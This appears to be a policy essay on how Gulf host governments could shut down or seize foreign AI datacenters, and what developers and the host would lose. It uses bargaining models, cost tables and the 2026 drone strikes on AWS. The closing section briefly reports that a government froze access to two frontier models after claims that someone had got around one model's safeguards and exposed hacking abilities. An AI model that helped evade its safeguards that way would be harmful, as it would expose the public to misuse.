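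The building itself recovered. Nebius, a company formed from Yandex's former European operations, took it over in July 2024, according to Data Center Map's *Nebius Mäntsälä Data Center*. The site reached 75 MW in 2026, according to World Construction Network's *Nebius to build AI factory*. BeBeez reports that Nebius chose not to use diesel generators in its newer buildings there, partly because the Finnish grid is so reliable. Without another source of backup power, those buildings would stop almost immediately if the host deliberately cut the electricity. Generators would keep a Gulf site running for a while, but the host could also stop the fuel deliveries.

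A host could limit a tenant's compute without cutting the power completely. Leicht suggests in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country renting out a large share of the world's compute could restrict supply by citing energy shortages, double bookings or necessary repairs. He is describing a country that wants to influence world prices, as oil exporters do, but the same excuses would work against a single tenant.

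### From excluding staff to taking the site

Excluding foreign staff would probably take longer to disrupt the datacenter. Engineers can monitor and control much of a cluster from abroad if the network stays open, and local technicians could do the most urgent repairs, but after some weeks the unrepaired faults would add up. The host could present the exclusion as a security measure, since some governments already restrict which nationalities can work on sensitive computer systems.

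A host that wants the site for itself could try to get it without sending in the police. It could press the owner to sell to a domestic company as a condition of continued operation, a tactic Quinn Emanuel mentions. It could also challenge the developer's right to the land. Most Gulf datacenters stand on land that their developers have a long-term right to use but do not own, according to Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025). A dispute over such a right would look more like a property case than a confiscation, though waiting for the right to expire could take decades.

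The Emirati side might be able to take over Stargate UAE simply by locking OpenAI and Oracle out. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, and it may own the chips as well. Its subsidiary Khazna, which has more than 70 percent of the national datacenter market according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), could look after the building. In the same article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, named seizing the chips as one form of Gulf leverage, along with freezing payments and returning to Chinese suppliers. He also expected the Gulf states to remain dependent on American chips for the foreseeable future.

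### What a seized datacenter needs to keep working

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A host that seized a datacenter could gain formal ownership under its own law in a day, but it would need longer to learn to run machines that other people had been operating.

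Cooling has to work continuously. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack (the cabinet that holds the computers). Large AI clusters now commonly exceed that, so they use liquid cooling, which has its own pumps, pipes and controls. Khazna has experience cooling buildings in the Gulf, where summer temperatures can pass 45°C, so the UAE could probably handle this part of the job.

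The computers would be harder to keep running. Stargate UAE's operators and its suppliers of chips and network equipment are all American companies. After a seizure the host would probably lose their engineers, software updates and replacement parts. If the American side had installed technical locks on the chips or the models, these could stop the machines from working at all.

Without locks, the host could keep part of the site running by taking parts from some machines to repair others. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 65,000 chips at the 3.1 kW per chip that Humain's plans imply. Even if the host could run only half of them, it would have more than 30,000 working chips.

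Inference would tolerate these conditions better than training. Different groups of machines can run separate copies of a model, so one group can fail while the others continue. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work together, so a fault in the network or a few machines can hold up the rest. A host with limited technical support could therefore answer requests with an existing model long before it could train a new one.

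### Which model would the host run?

The host could try to use the developer's model weights if they were on site and accessible, or it could steal a copy. It could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models, so seized chips would be useful even if the host never obtained the American company's weights.

Strong downloadable models lower the value of stolen weights. If downloadable models stay six months behind the best closed model, a stolen copy of that model would stay ahead of them for about six months, until a newer published model matched it. After that, the host could keep switching to newer published models, while the stolen one would not improve. A thief would gain more if companies stopped publishing strong models, or if the closed models pulled further ahead.

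Downloadable models also weaken the case for seizing anything. A government that wants an AI system for its ministries or police can run one on chips it already owns, and the Emirati government can now buy more American chips without individual licences. A seizure would only give it more compute. Leicht distinguishes between having enough compute for a country's most sensitive tasks and having enough for all its inference. The sensitive tasks require far less, and the UAE would not need a foreign campus for them.

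The extra chips would let a government apply AI to many more people or problems at once. Amodei fears that a sufficiently powerful system could read and make sense of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with their government. A model several months behind the best might be good enough for a government to watch its own population, but it would be less useful against a foreign government with better models and more compute.

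### Can a seized site advance AI?

Amodei argues that having a large datacenter "does not confer the ability to push the frontier", and Leicht's account of training supports this. Leicht wrote that frontier training needs first-rate researchers as well as very large amounts of compute, and counted xAI as perhaps the only ambitious latecomer to have caught up. A host that seized OpenAI's datacenter would not acquire OpenAI's researchers, and any engineers working at the site could leave or refuse to help.

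Good downloadable models show that companies outside the leading group can get close to it. But those companies have experienced research teams as well as chips. Most governments have not gained such teams by buying compute, and they would not gain them by seizing it.

The best objection to Amodei's argument is in his own essay. He worries that each generation of AI can help design and train the next, which could give the leader a runaway advantage. If models can do more of the research, a host with a powerful model and many chips needs fewer human researchers. It could use some of the seized machines to run the model to do research and the rest for experiments.

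Even so, the leading companies would have the same advantage on a larger scale, with newer models, more chips and their own researchers. The host could probably adapt a downloaded model to Arabic, military planning or another special purpose, and it might make real improvements, but it is much less likely to overtake the leaders. So Amodei's claim holds if pushing the frontier means producing the world's best model, but it doesn't imply that the host's model could never improve.

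### Why the chips lose value

A chip loses value when better ones appear, even though it still runs as fast as before. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a company with a limited power supply wants to replace its old ones. Customers also pay less for older capacity. A host government that seized a datacenter would have trouble getting replacements, and some of its machines would break each year.

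The host's share of the world's compute would shrink too. Suppose a seized site held 5 percent of the total and the total doubled every year. The host's share would fall to 2.5 percent after one year and about 0.6 percent after three, even if every chip still worked. If 5 percent of the chips also failed each year, the share after three years would be just over 0.5 percent.

Leicht notes that older chips can still serve ordinary inference, while training benefits from the newest ones. Cheap electricity would also make it worthwhile for a Gulf host to run old machines longer than a company elsewhere would. A government that only wanted to run a surveillance system or public services could use the seized chips for several years.

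Those years could also matter in a crisis. Leicht considers seizing imported chips "strategic suicide" in ordinary economic conditions, but he thinks the choice could look different if conflict between the United States and China escalated and AI capability seemed likely to decide it. A host that changed sides could then move a large amount of compute from one camp to the other. His example was the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he thought the UAE might have through 2026. Deliveries have been much slower than forecast, so a change of sides today would move far less compute.

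## What would a foreign developer lose?

If every AI chip in the Gulf stopped tomorrow, American developers would lose little, because few of the planned datacenters are running. The loss would grow quickly if the large campuses opened and one developer came to depend on them.

### How much compute is in the Gulf

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that in May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute and China had 14 percent. That left about 11 percent for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf.

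The Gulf has probably not gained much since. The two export licences of November 2025 covered enough chips for roughly 200 MW across the UAE and Saudi Arabia. That is about the size of a single US site, OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, which was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 MW by December 2025. G42 may have received more chips since July 2026.

The plans are much larger. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar want 8 to 10 GW between them, according to the Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI datacenters will draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. If the three countries finished everything by then, they would hold at most 8 to 10 percent of the total. They probably won't finish by then, because running 10 GW all year takes about 88 terawatt-hours, equal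 to 11 percent of the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

Exposure also differs between companies. OpenAI agreed to take 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus, a fifth of the total. But as of September 2026 it had not signed a lease and the deal appeared stalled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Until OpenAI moves in, the UAE can shut down little of what it owns or runs beyond the local inference service.

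xAI could end up more dependent on the Gulf than OpenAI. The datacenter it announced with Humain would draw about 500 MW, slightly more than the 460 MW of gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute and would hardly notice the loss of a site that size.

The loss would also be small for Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, it would take ten and a half days to install 65,000 chips, about as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold. Amazon's chips are not all as powerful as Nvidia's newest, so matching the site's computing power would take somewhat longer.

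### Which work could move

While training a model, a company regularly saves a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue. If the cluster fails, engineers load the last copy onto other machines and resume training. A run on 65,000 chips that saves every hour can lose at most 65,000 chip-hours of work, or $650,000 at a rental price of $10 per chip-hour.

Waiting for replacement chips costs far more. The same 65,000 chips would rent for about $109 million a week. The developer could restart on half as many, but the run would take about twice as long. To restart, it also needs a recent copy outside the host country. If the host blocked the network before cutting the power, the developer would lose all the work since it last sent a copy abroad.

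Inference can move faster, since other datacenters may already be running the same model. Customers would be farther from the machines, but the added delay would be small. Frankfurt is about 4,800 km from Abu Dhabi, and light in a fibre-optic cable covers that distance and back in about 50 milliseconds. Real cable routes are longer, but a chatbot often takes seconds to answer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this delay is insignificant for most AI use today, but expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation.

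Data rules are a firmer obstacle to moving work elsewhere. Some countries require certain work, such as processing government or personal data, to stay within their borders. A developer that lost its only site in the UAE could not legally do that work from Frankfurt. But many of the customers affected would be the host's own ministries, banks and hospitals. A general shutdown would hurt them first, so a host would want to spare the machines that serve them.

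The new location need not cost much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 to rent an older generation of Nvidia chips. Prices in most of the countries they studied were within 10 percent of one another. The developer's main problem would be finding enough available chips at any price.

### What happened when Iran struck Amazon's datacenters

No host has yet shut down a large foreign AI datacenter to win concessions. The closest large case is Iran's attack on AWS in March 2026. Drones hit two facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

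AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of datacenters with separate power and network connections, so that a fault in one zone does not stop the others. The UAE region has three zones. Customers began to report failures in two of them on the first day, when about 60 AWS services were down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The outages spread to banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

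Iran hit the Bahrain region again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike of the spring, in early April, knocked out several zones completely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's datacenters in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

On April 30 AWS told customers repairs would take several months. It advised them to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and to restore the rest from remote backups, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Some programs in the UAE were still working normally. Careem, a Dubai company, had moved its systems overnight and resumed operations, according to daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*.

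Other customers never got their data back. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in one of the three UAE zones. Damage across several zones had also taken the Bahrain region effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Customers with copies in another country lost time and money but kept their data.

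### What the strikes cost Amazon

Amazon has not published a total. It waived all March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and was still not billing there at the end of April, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* (2026). If the two regions normally earned $150 million a month, they brought in about 1.2 percent of AWS's revenue, which averaged about $12.5 billion a month in the first quarter.

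Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to regulators for the first quarter, includes charges for the damaged datacenters in a $447 million line that also covers write-downs of other assets and some routine accounting costs. The same line was $308 million a year earlier. The damage charges in that line for the quarter were therefore about $139 million if the other items stayed the same, and at most $447 million. Later quarters may include more, since Iran struck again in July and AWS gave up on one zone in September.

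These losses barely slowed the company. Amazon (2026) reports that AWS's sales grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, to an annual pace of $184 billion. Some customers who left the Gulf regions presumably kept paying Amazon for service elsewhere.

### How a shutdown by the host would differ

After Iran burned Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf, the host governments wanted them running again as much as Amazon did. In a dispute with its host, a company would need that government's permission to restart, so repairs alone would not be enough. The host could also end the outage in a day by restoring the power, whereas Iran could not undo the fire damage.

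A host that only cut the power would leave the machines and stored data intact. Customers would lose access, but they could get their records back when the dispute ended. Moving the records out during the dispute would be harder. Careem's overnight move depended on working network connections, which a host could also block when it cut the power.

A host government can also act against every zone in its country at once. AWS's facilities have backup power, water and communications, but AGSI, a Washington think tank that studies the Gulf, noted that their physical security is designed mainly to keep out intruders. Iran overcame the protection of separate zones by hitting several of them. The UAE government would not need to attack any, because all three are under its jurisdiction. Keeping a second copy elsewhere in the Emirates would therefore not protect a customer against a government order,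 though it would help in a fire.

The machines were different too. Banks and delivery companies mostly use general-purpose servers, which AWS has plenty of in other regions. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of scarce AI chips. The speed of Careem's recovery is therefore weak evidence of how fast OpenAI could replace 200 MW. The AWS case is better evidence of what happens to local users and their data.

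### The Carnegie estimate of what a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes one country a better place for an AI datacenter than another. They imagined the same 100 MW site in ten countries, including the United States and the UAE, and estimated twelve years of costs and revenues for each.

The site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. Each chip rents for $10 an hour at first, and the price falls as newer chips appear. Customers use 70 percent of the available hours. The model covers construction, power, staff and taxes, and assumes that later generations of chips will be about as profitable as this one. After twelve years, the model values the business at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation, because a dollar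 received later is worth less than a dollar now.

On these assumptions, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening it a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of that value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million.

The discount rate explains nearly all of the $550 million. At 6 percent, $10 billion of value received a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, or $570 million less. In the model, a delayed site still earns its money, only later. The owner also has not yet paid for most of the equipment, since the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A host that delays a building permit would impose this kind of cost. Stopping a site that is already running would cost the owner much more, because it has already bought the chips, which lose value while idle.

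The model also estimates the value of building in the Gulf. Before the war, a 100 MW site took about 22 months to build in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Mainly because of that speed, the UAE ranked first of the ten countries, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. For a $10 billion site, the advantage is about $350 million.

War could easily remove the UAE site's advantage over the American one. In one scenario, fighting delays construction by six months, raises the cost of everything except computing equipment by 10 percent, and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. That makes the UAE site worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In a longer war, with a year's delay and higher costs, it is worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE falls to sixth place. In July, after the fighting had resumed, two of the three researchers wrote in Just Security that returns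 in the UAE would probably fall below American ones even in the milder scenario.

The paper's scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. The paper cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price, it is five to ten times the premium in the scenarios. Owners might insure only part of a site, though, and the price could fall once the fighting stops.

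### The loss at 200 MW and at 1 GW

The model's revenue figure gives a rough estimate of what a shutdown would cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. The table rounds this up to $200 million and assumes that:

- larger sites earn in proportion, so 200 MW earns $400 million a month and 1 GW earns $2 billion;
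- the chips are new, and their rental price stays the same for the whole year;
- an owner whose site stops saves only its electricity, worth 5 percent of revenue;
- a tenant stops paying rent when its site stops, had been paying the market price, and has to pay 20 percent more for replacement chips;
- each dollar of compute that the tenant rents brings in $1.50 from its own customers;
- and a 1 GW site costs $30 billion to $38 billion to build and equip, as in the published estimates for Stargate UAE.

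| What happens | Who loses | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | Owner | $1.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| A running site stops for a month | Owner | $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| A running site stops for a year | Owner | $4.6 billion | $23 billion |
| The site stops; the tenant finds other chips at once and uses them for a year | Tenant | $1 billion | $4.8 billion |
| The site stops; the tenant waits three months for other chips and uses them for nine | Tenant | $1.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
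| The host keeps the building and equipment | Owner | $6 billion to $7.6 billion | $30 billion to $38 billion |

The first row scales up Carnegie's estimate for an American site. Adding all of the last row to years of lost revenue would count some of the loss twice, because the price of a chip already reflects what its buyer expects to earn from it.

The revenue figures are probably too high. A 1 GW site earning $24 billion a year would pay back its construction cost in less than two years. Large customers on long contracts usually get discounts, and the price of renting a chip falls as it ages. If a chip rented for $5 an hour instead of $10, every loss in the table except those in the first and last rows would be half as large. The model also implies about 39,000 chips in 100 MW, while Humain's plans imply only about 32,000. Using the lower number would reduce the revenue by a sixth.

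Other omissions make the table's figures too low. They exclude losses from falling behind a competitor. A developer that loses three months of training may release its next model late and lose customers who do not come back. The developer could also lose rent it has paid in advance.

Before the war, choosing the UAE over the United States was worth about $350 million per 100 MW over the life of the site. An early shutdown of less than two months would cancel that gain for an owner, as would a roughly one-in-ten chance of losing the building and equipment without compensation. A tenant such as OpenAI would risk less of its own money.

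### Spare capacity and concentration

The biggest uncertainty for a tenant is how quickly it could find other chips, and the market is tight. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in the summer that the company would not have enough capacity to meet this year's demand, even after raising its planned spending to $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In October he said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. A developer that lost a site would therefore have to outbid other customers or wait.

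A developer could wait more easily if it lost only a little compute. Every developer has some work it can postpone, such as experiments or service for free users. A company with 5 GW that lost 200 MW would lose 4 percent of its compute and could drop its least valuable work. If it lost 1 GW, or 20 percent, it might have to limit paying customers' use or stop a major training run. For a company with only 1.5 GW, losing 1 GW would threaten the whole business. The harm per chip rises with the share lost, so the table's assumption that losses grow in proportion to the size of the site probably understates the harm to a developer with most of its compute in one place.

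The same applies to the world market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and think a host that could credibly take even a single-digit share of global compute offline could probably inflict real costs. They do not estimate those costs. Suppose buyers cut their use by half a percent for every 1 percent rise in price. Removing 1 percent of the world's compute would raise rental prices by about 2 percent, and removing 8 percent would raise them by about 16 percent. Companies that had never used a Gulf datacenter would pay more, while the owners of datacenters elsewhere would profit.

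A developer could protect itself by keeping spare chips idle, but at the prices in the table it would lose about $2 billion of revenue per idle gigawatt every month, whether or not the host ever acted. It would be much cheaper for the developer to limit how much of its compute it puts in any one country.

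## When would a threat be believed?

A threat to shut down a datacenter is worth something only if the developer expects the host to carry it out. Economists and strategists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in mining, oil and military standoffs. Their methods give a rough idea of what a host could gain from a threat that is believed, as well as reasons a developer might not believe it.

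### Before and after construction

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can choose another country, so the host offers good terms. After building the mine, the company cannot leave without losing its investment, so the host can demand a larger share. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls this the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

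Economists disagree about how well it applies outside mining and oil. Some researchers found that power in Mexico's car industry moved towards the foreign companies, because local firms came to depend on them and lobbied for them. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1990) mention this evidence but conclude from their own model that the host's share tends to grow in manufacturing too, unless such effects are especially strong.

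An AI datacenter is as hard to move as a mine, but like a car factory it needs new equipment from abroad. Copper ore will be just as usable in ten years, while a datacenter's owner may want new chips after four. The host's position is therefore strongest just after a large delivery of chips and weakens as they age.

### What a believed threat would earn

Suppose a shutdown would cost the developer L and the host C. The host asks for a payment, p, to keep the site running. If the developer pays, it is better off by L − p than under a shutdown, and the host is better off by p + C, since it receives the payment and avoids its own loss.

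The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two equally strong bargainers would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, which here is (L − p)(p + C). The two gains always add up to L + C, whatever the payment. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so L − p = p + C, and therefore:

p = (L − C)/2

The table uses invented figures in billions of dollars, with L = 4 throughout.

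| What a shutdown costs the host (C) | Payment to the host (p) |
|---|---|
| −1 (the host gains from the shutdown) | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 |

With C = 1, the host gets 1.5, and each side is 2.5 better off than under a shutdown. With C = 6, the formula implies that the host pays the developer. No government would make a threat that led to it paying, so in practice the host gains nothing from this threat. The top row fits a country short of electricity, as Kazakhstan was when it cut off its cryptocurrency miners.

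An L of 4 is plausible, given the previous section's estimate of $4.8 billion for a tenant that lost 1 GW for a year but found other chips at once. Equal bargaining power is a bigger assumption. If a patient host could get three-quarters of the combined gain of 5 in the second row, its payment would rise from 1.5 to 2.75.

### Why a developer might refuse to pay

If the developer refuses, the host still has to decide whether to cut the power, though the formula assumes that a shutdown follows automatically. If C is 1, cutting the power would cost the host $1 billion, while backing down would only embarrass it. A host that cared only about this dispute would back down, and a developer that expected this would pay nothing, however large L was.

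People often threaten to do things they would rather not do when the time comes. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, put this problem at the centre of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The economist Friedman discusses a medieval case in *The Hostage Problem*. King Stephen of England held the baron John Marshal's young son to guarantee a truce. When John broke the truce, Stephen threatened to hang the boy. John reportedly replied that he could make better sons, and Stephen spared the child. By then, hanging him would have gained the king very little.

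One way Schelling suggested to make a threat more believable is to give up the freedom to back down. A host could pass a law requiring the grid operator to disconnect any datacenter that had not met some condition by a certain date. But Gulf monarchs can repeal a law overnight, so it would bind them less than it would a government with a strong parliament and courts. A public deadline, like the one the UAE set for BlackBerry in 2010, might work better because the ruler would look weak if it passed without action.

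The host could also divide a large threat into small ones. It might cut power to one building for a day, then to two buildings for a week. Each step would do the host little harm, so the developer would have more reason to believe the host would take the next one. But the developer could use the time to move its work elsewhere.

The host can also get some payment when the developer only suspects that it might act. If the chance of a shutdown after a refusal is q, both expected losses are multiplied by q, and the payment becomes q(L − C)/2. With L = 4, C = 1 and a one-in-five chance, the host gets 0.3 instead of 1.5. This may be the most realistic version for the Gulf, where a developer would struggle to tell what a small circle of decision-makers intended.

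### When a host would leave a site alone

A seizure differs from a shutdown because the host gets something it can use, so the developer has to consider whether the host would take the site even if nobody had refused a demand.

Thomas and Worrall (1994) model this choice, assuming that no court can force a host government to keep its contract with a foreign company. Each year the company decides how much to invest, and the project then produces some output. The host can take its agreed share or keep everything, but if it keeps everything, the company never invests there again. The host therefore honours the deal only if its agreed share this year, plus the present value of all its later shares, is at least as large as this year's whole output.

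A simpler version compares one seizure with a steady income. Let b be what the host gains each year from good relations, starting next year. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. Next year's benefit is worth bδ today, the following year's is worth bδ², and so on. Added up for ever, these come to bδ/(1 − δ). If S is the gain from seizing the site, the host leaves it alone when:

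bδ/(1 − δ) ≥ S

Suppose the benefits are $2 billion a year, the host's discount factor δ is 0.9, and a seizure would be worth $10 billion. The future benefits are then worth $2 billion × 0.9/0.1 = $18 billion, so the host refrains. A less patient government, with a δ of 0.8, would value the same benefits at only $8 billion and would seize the site. In this example, the host refrains if δ is above about 0.83. A patient host may also seize the site if it expects the benefits to end soon.

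The developer should believe the impatient host's threat, because the host would be $2 billion better off if it seized the site. The developer could prevent the seizure by raising the host's benefits from $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, which would make keeping the arrangement worth $10 billion to the host, as much as seizure. A government that would otherwise seize the site could therefore get an extra half a billion dollars a year, while one that preferred the existing arrangement would have to bluff to get more.

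Thomas and Worrall assume that the host cannot run the project alone. If it could run the project, but less efficiently, they would add the value of doing so to the host's gain from seizure. For a datacenter, that value would depend on how long the host could keep the chips working without American engineers and parts. Strong downloadable models increase that value because the host would not need to steal a model.

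### Starting small and holding something back

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company protects itself by delaying its payments to the host and by investing less at first than would be most profitable. As the payments come closer, the host has more to lose from a seizure, so the company can safely invest more. The company's expected profits fall over time, much as Vernon described.

One of their examples shows how a good year can tempt the host to seize the output. An investment of 1 produces nothing in half of all years and 4 in the other half, so the average profit is 1. Suppose the company gives the host all of that profit by paying it 2 in each good year. In a good year, the host can take 2 and expect an average of 1 a year afterwards, or take all 4 and end the relationship. It keeps the deal only if δ is at least two-thirds. If the company paid the host less, δ would have to be higher.

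Real companies have used similar methods. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies divided investments into stages, although this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when a government demanded better terms. Imperial Oil did the same with a Canadian oil project, which it cancelled in 1981 and later resumed in six stages.

Companies almost have to deliver AI chips in stages, because Nvidia can't deliver next year's chips today. A host that seized this year's chips would have to do without the next generation. This protection is weaker if the host can stockpile. Until April 2027, G42 can import chips for itself and other approved users without individual licences. A very large order before that date would give the host more to gain from seizure and reduce what Washington could withhold for the next year or two.

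### Hostages on both sides

Giving the other side something valuable can make both sides more willing to trade. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished threats, which people make in conflicts, from commitments, which support exchange. He noted that both usually accompany specialised, irreversible investments.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, works this out for a supplier that must buy special equipment before knowing whether a customer will cancel. Suppose the product is equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the customer. The equipment costs $10 and has no other use, and making the product then costs another $30. To break even, the supplier has to charge $50, and at that price the customer cancels half the time.

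Now the customer posts a hostage worth $10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of $40. The customer goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than $30 to it, which is 70 percent of the time. Its average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50 because it has given the supplier a way to penalize it for canceling.

Gulf investments in the United States could serve as hostages. A government with billions of dollars in American companies has more to lose from a quarrel, so a developer can trust it with a larger datacenter. But Williamson points out that the holder of a hostage may invent a breach to keep it. He therefore suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the other side has less reason to want her. A frozen investment account has a similar advantage, because the owner loses the use of the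 money but the US Treasury can't spend it. Washington therefore gains little by inventing a dispute.

### What the host would lose

If G42 owns Stargate UAE and shuts OpenAI out, its first loss is the rent. At the rental prices in the previous section, an idle gigawatt would cost its owner about $23 billion a year, while the tenant might lose only $4.8 billion. Under the formula, OpenAI would have no reason to pay anything, even if Washington did nothing.

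The host could avoid most of this loss by renting the machines to someone else. AI chips are in short supply, and several other American companies have approval to use them in the UAE. A threat to rent OpenAI's capacity to a competitor when its contract ends would therefore be much easier to believe than a threat to leave the machines idle.

Retaliation could make a shutdown far more expensive for the host. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the May 2025 agreements, noted that Washington could retract or limit export licences if it believed the Gulf states had broken the terms. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would fill about 310 MW. In Carnegie's financial model, 100 MW is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner, so permanently losing one year's chips could cost G42 up to $31 billion. If the chips merely came a year late,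 the loss would be about $1.7 billion. Carnegie's rental prices are probably too high, and G42 might not keep all the profit, but the gap between the two figures matters more than either figure. With L at $4.8 billion and no loss of rent, a host could still hope for about $1.6 billion if it expected only a one-year delay, but for nothing if it expected a permanent ban.

The Gulf states have invested heavily in the companies they might threaten. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) lists many of these investments. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Humain invested $3 billion in xAI. Mubadala bought much of the Anthropic stake held by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If the UAE shut down a large OpenAI site, MGX's stake in the company would lose value even before Washington responded. An American president could then freeze Emirati assets under emergency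 powers.

The much larger figures in the headlines are for promised investment. According to Phenomenal World, MGX and G42 have committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The United States can't freeze that money before it arrives, and the Emiratis could threaten to withhold it.

Defence is probably the largest part of C and the hardest to estimate. Iran has attacked the Gulf states repeatedly this year. The UAE's Patriot and THAAD air-defence batteries are American-made and need American interceptors and parts. American forces also use Al Dhafra Air Base, near the Stargate site. A delay in delivering interceptors during a war could do the UAE more harm than any datacenter is worth. Washington would be reluctant to delay them, though, since the same interceptors protect American troops and American companies' buildings.

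Other investors would notice a seizure even if the US government did nothing. Most of the planned Abu Dhabi campus does not exist yet, and it needs tenants who could go to other countries instead. A surcharge on power for every large datacenter would probably frighten those tenants less than the arrest of an OpenAI engineer. The milder measures therefore have a lower C as well as a lower L, and a developer has more reason to expect them.

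### Would Washington retaliate?

Thomas and Worrall wrote that the United States had in practice been reluctant to punish governments that took American property, for fear of damaging its relations with them. They assumed in their model that a company generally can't expect concrete support from its own government or from other multinationals.

The United States has tried automatic punishment. After Brazil nationalised a telecommunications company in 1962, Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment. It required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and failed to meet its legal obligations within six months. The law was supposed to make the threat believable by removing the president's choice, much as Schelling would have advised.

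The president used the amendment to cut off aid only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised some American oil companies' distribution facilities. The Sri Lankan government responded by nationalising nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities. As Thomas and Worrall explain, it had already lost the aid and had nothing further to lose. Congress weakened the amendment and had effectively dropped it by 1973.

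A complete chip ban could have the same effect in the Gulf. A host that had already lost every future delivery would have less reason to spare the American datacenters still running. Washington would do better to stop one shipment, say what the host must do to have it released, and keep the option of stopping later ones.

### What the June 2026 restriction did

The United States can also withdraw access to frontier models, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for those inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

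The government acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports described a technique that exposed serious hacking abilities. Anthropic disagreed. It wrote that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department began to relax the order two weeks later, on June 26, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access to that model (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) counted 18 days without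 the two models.

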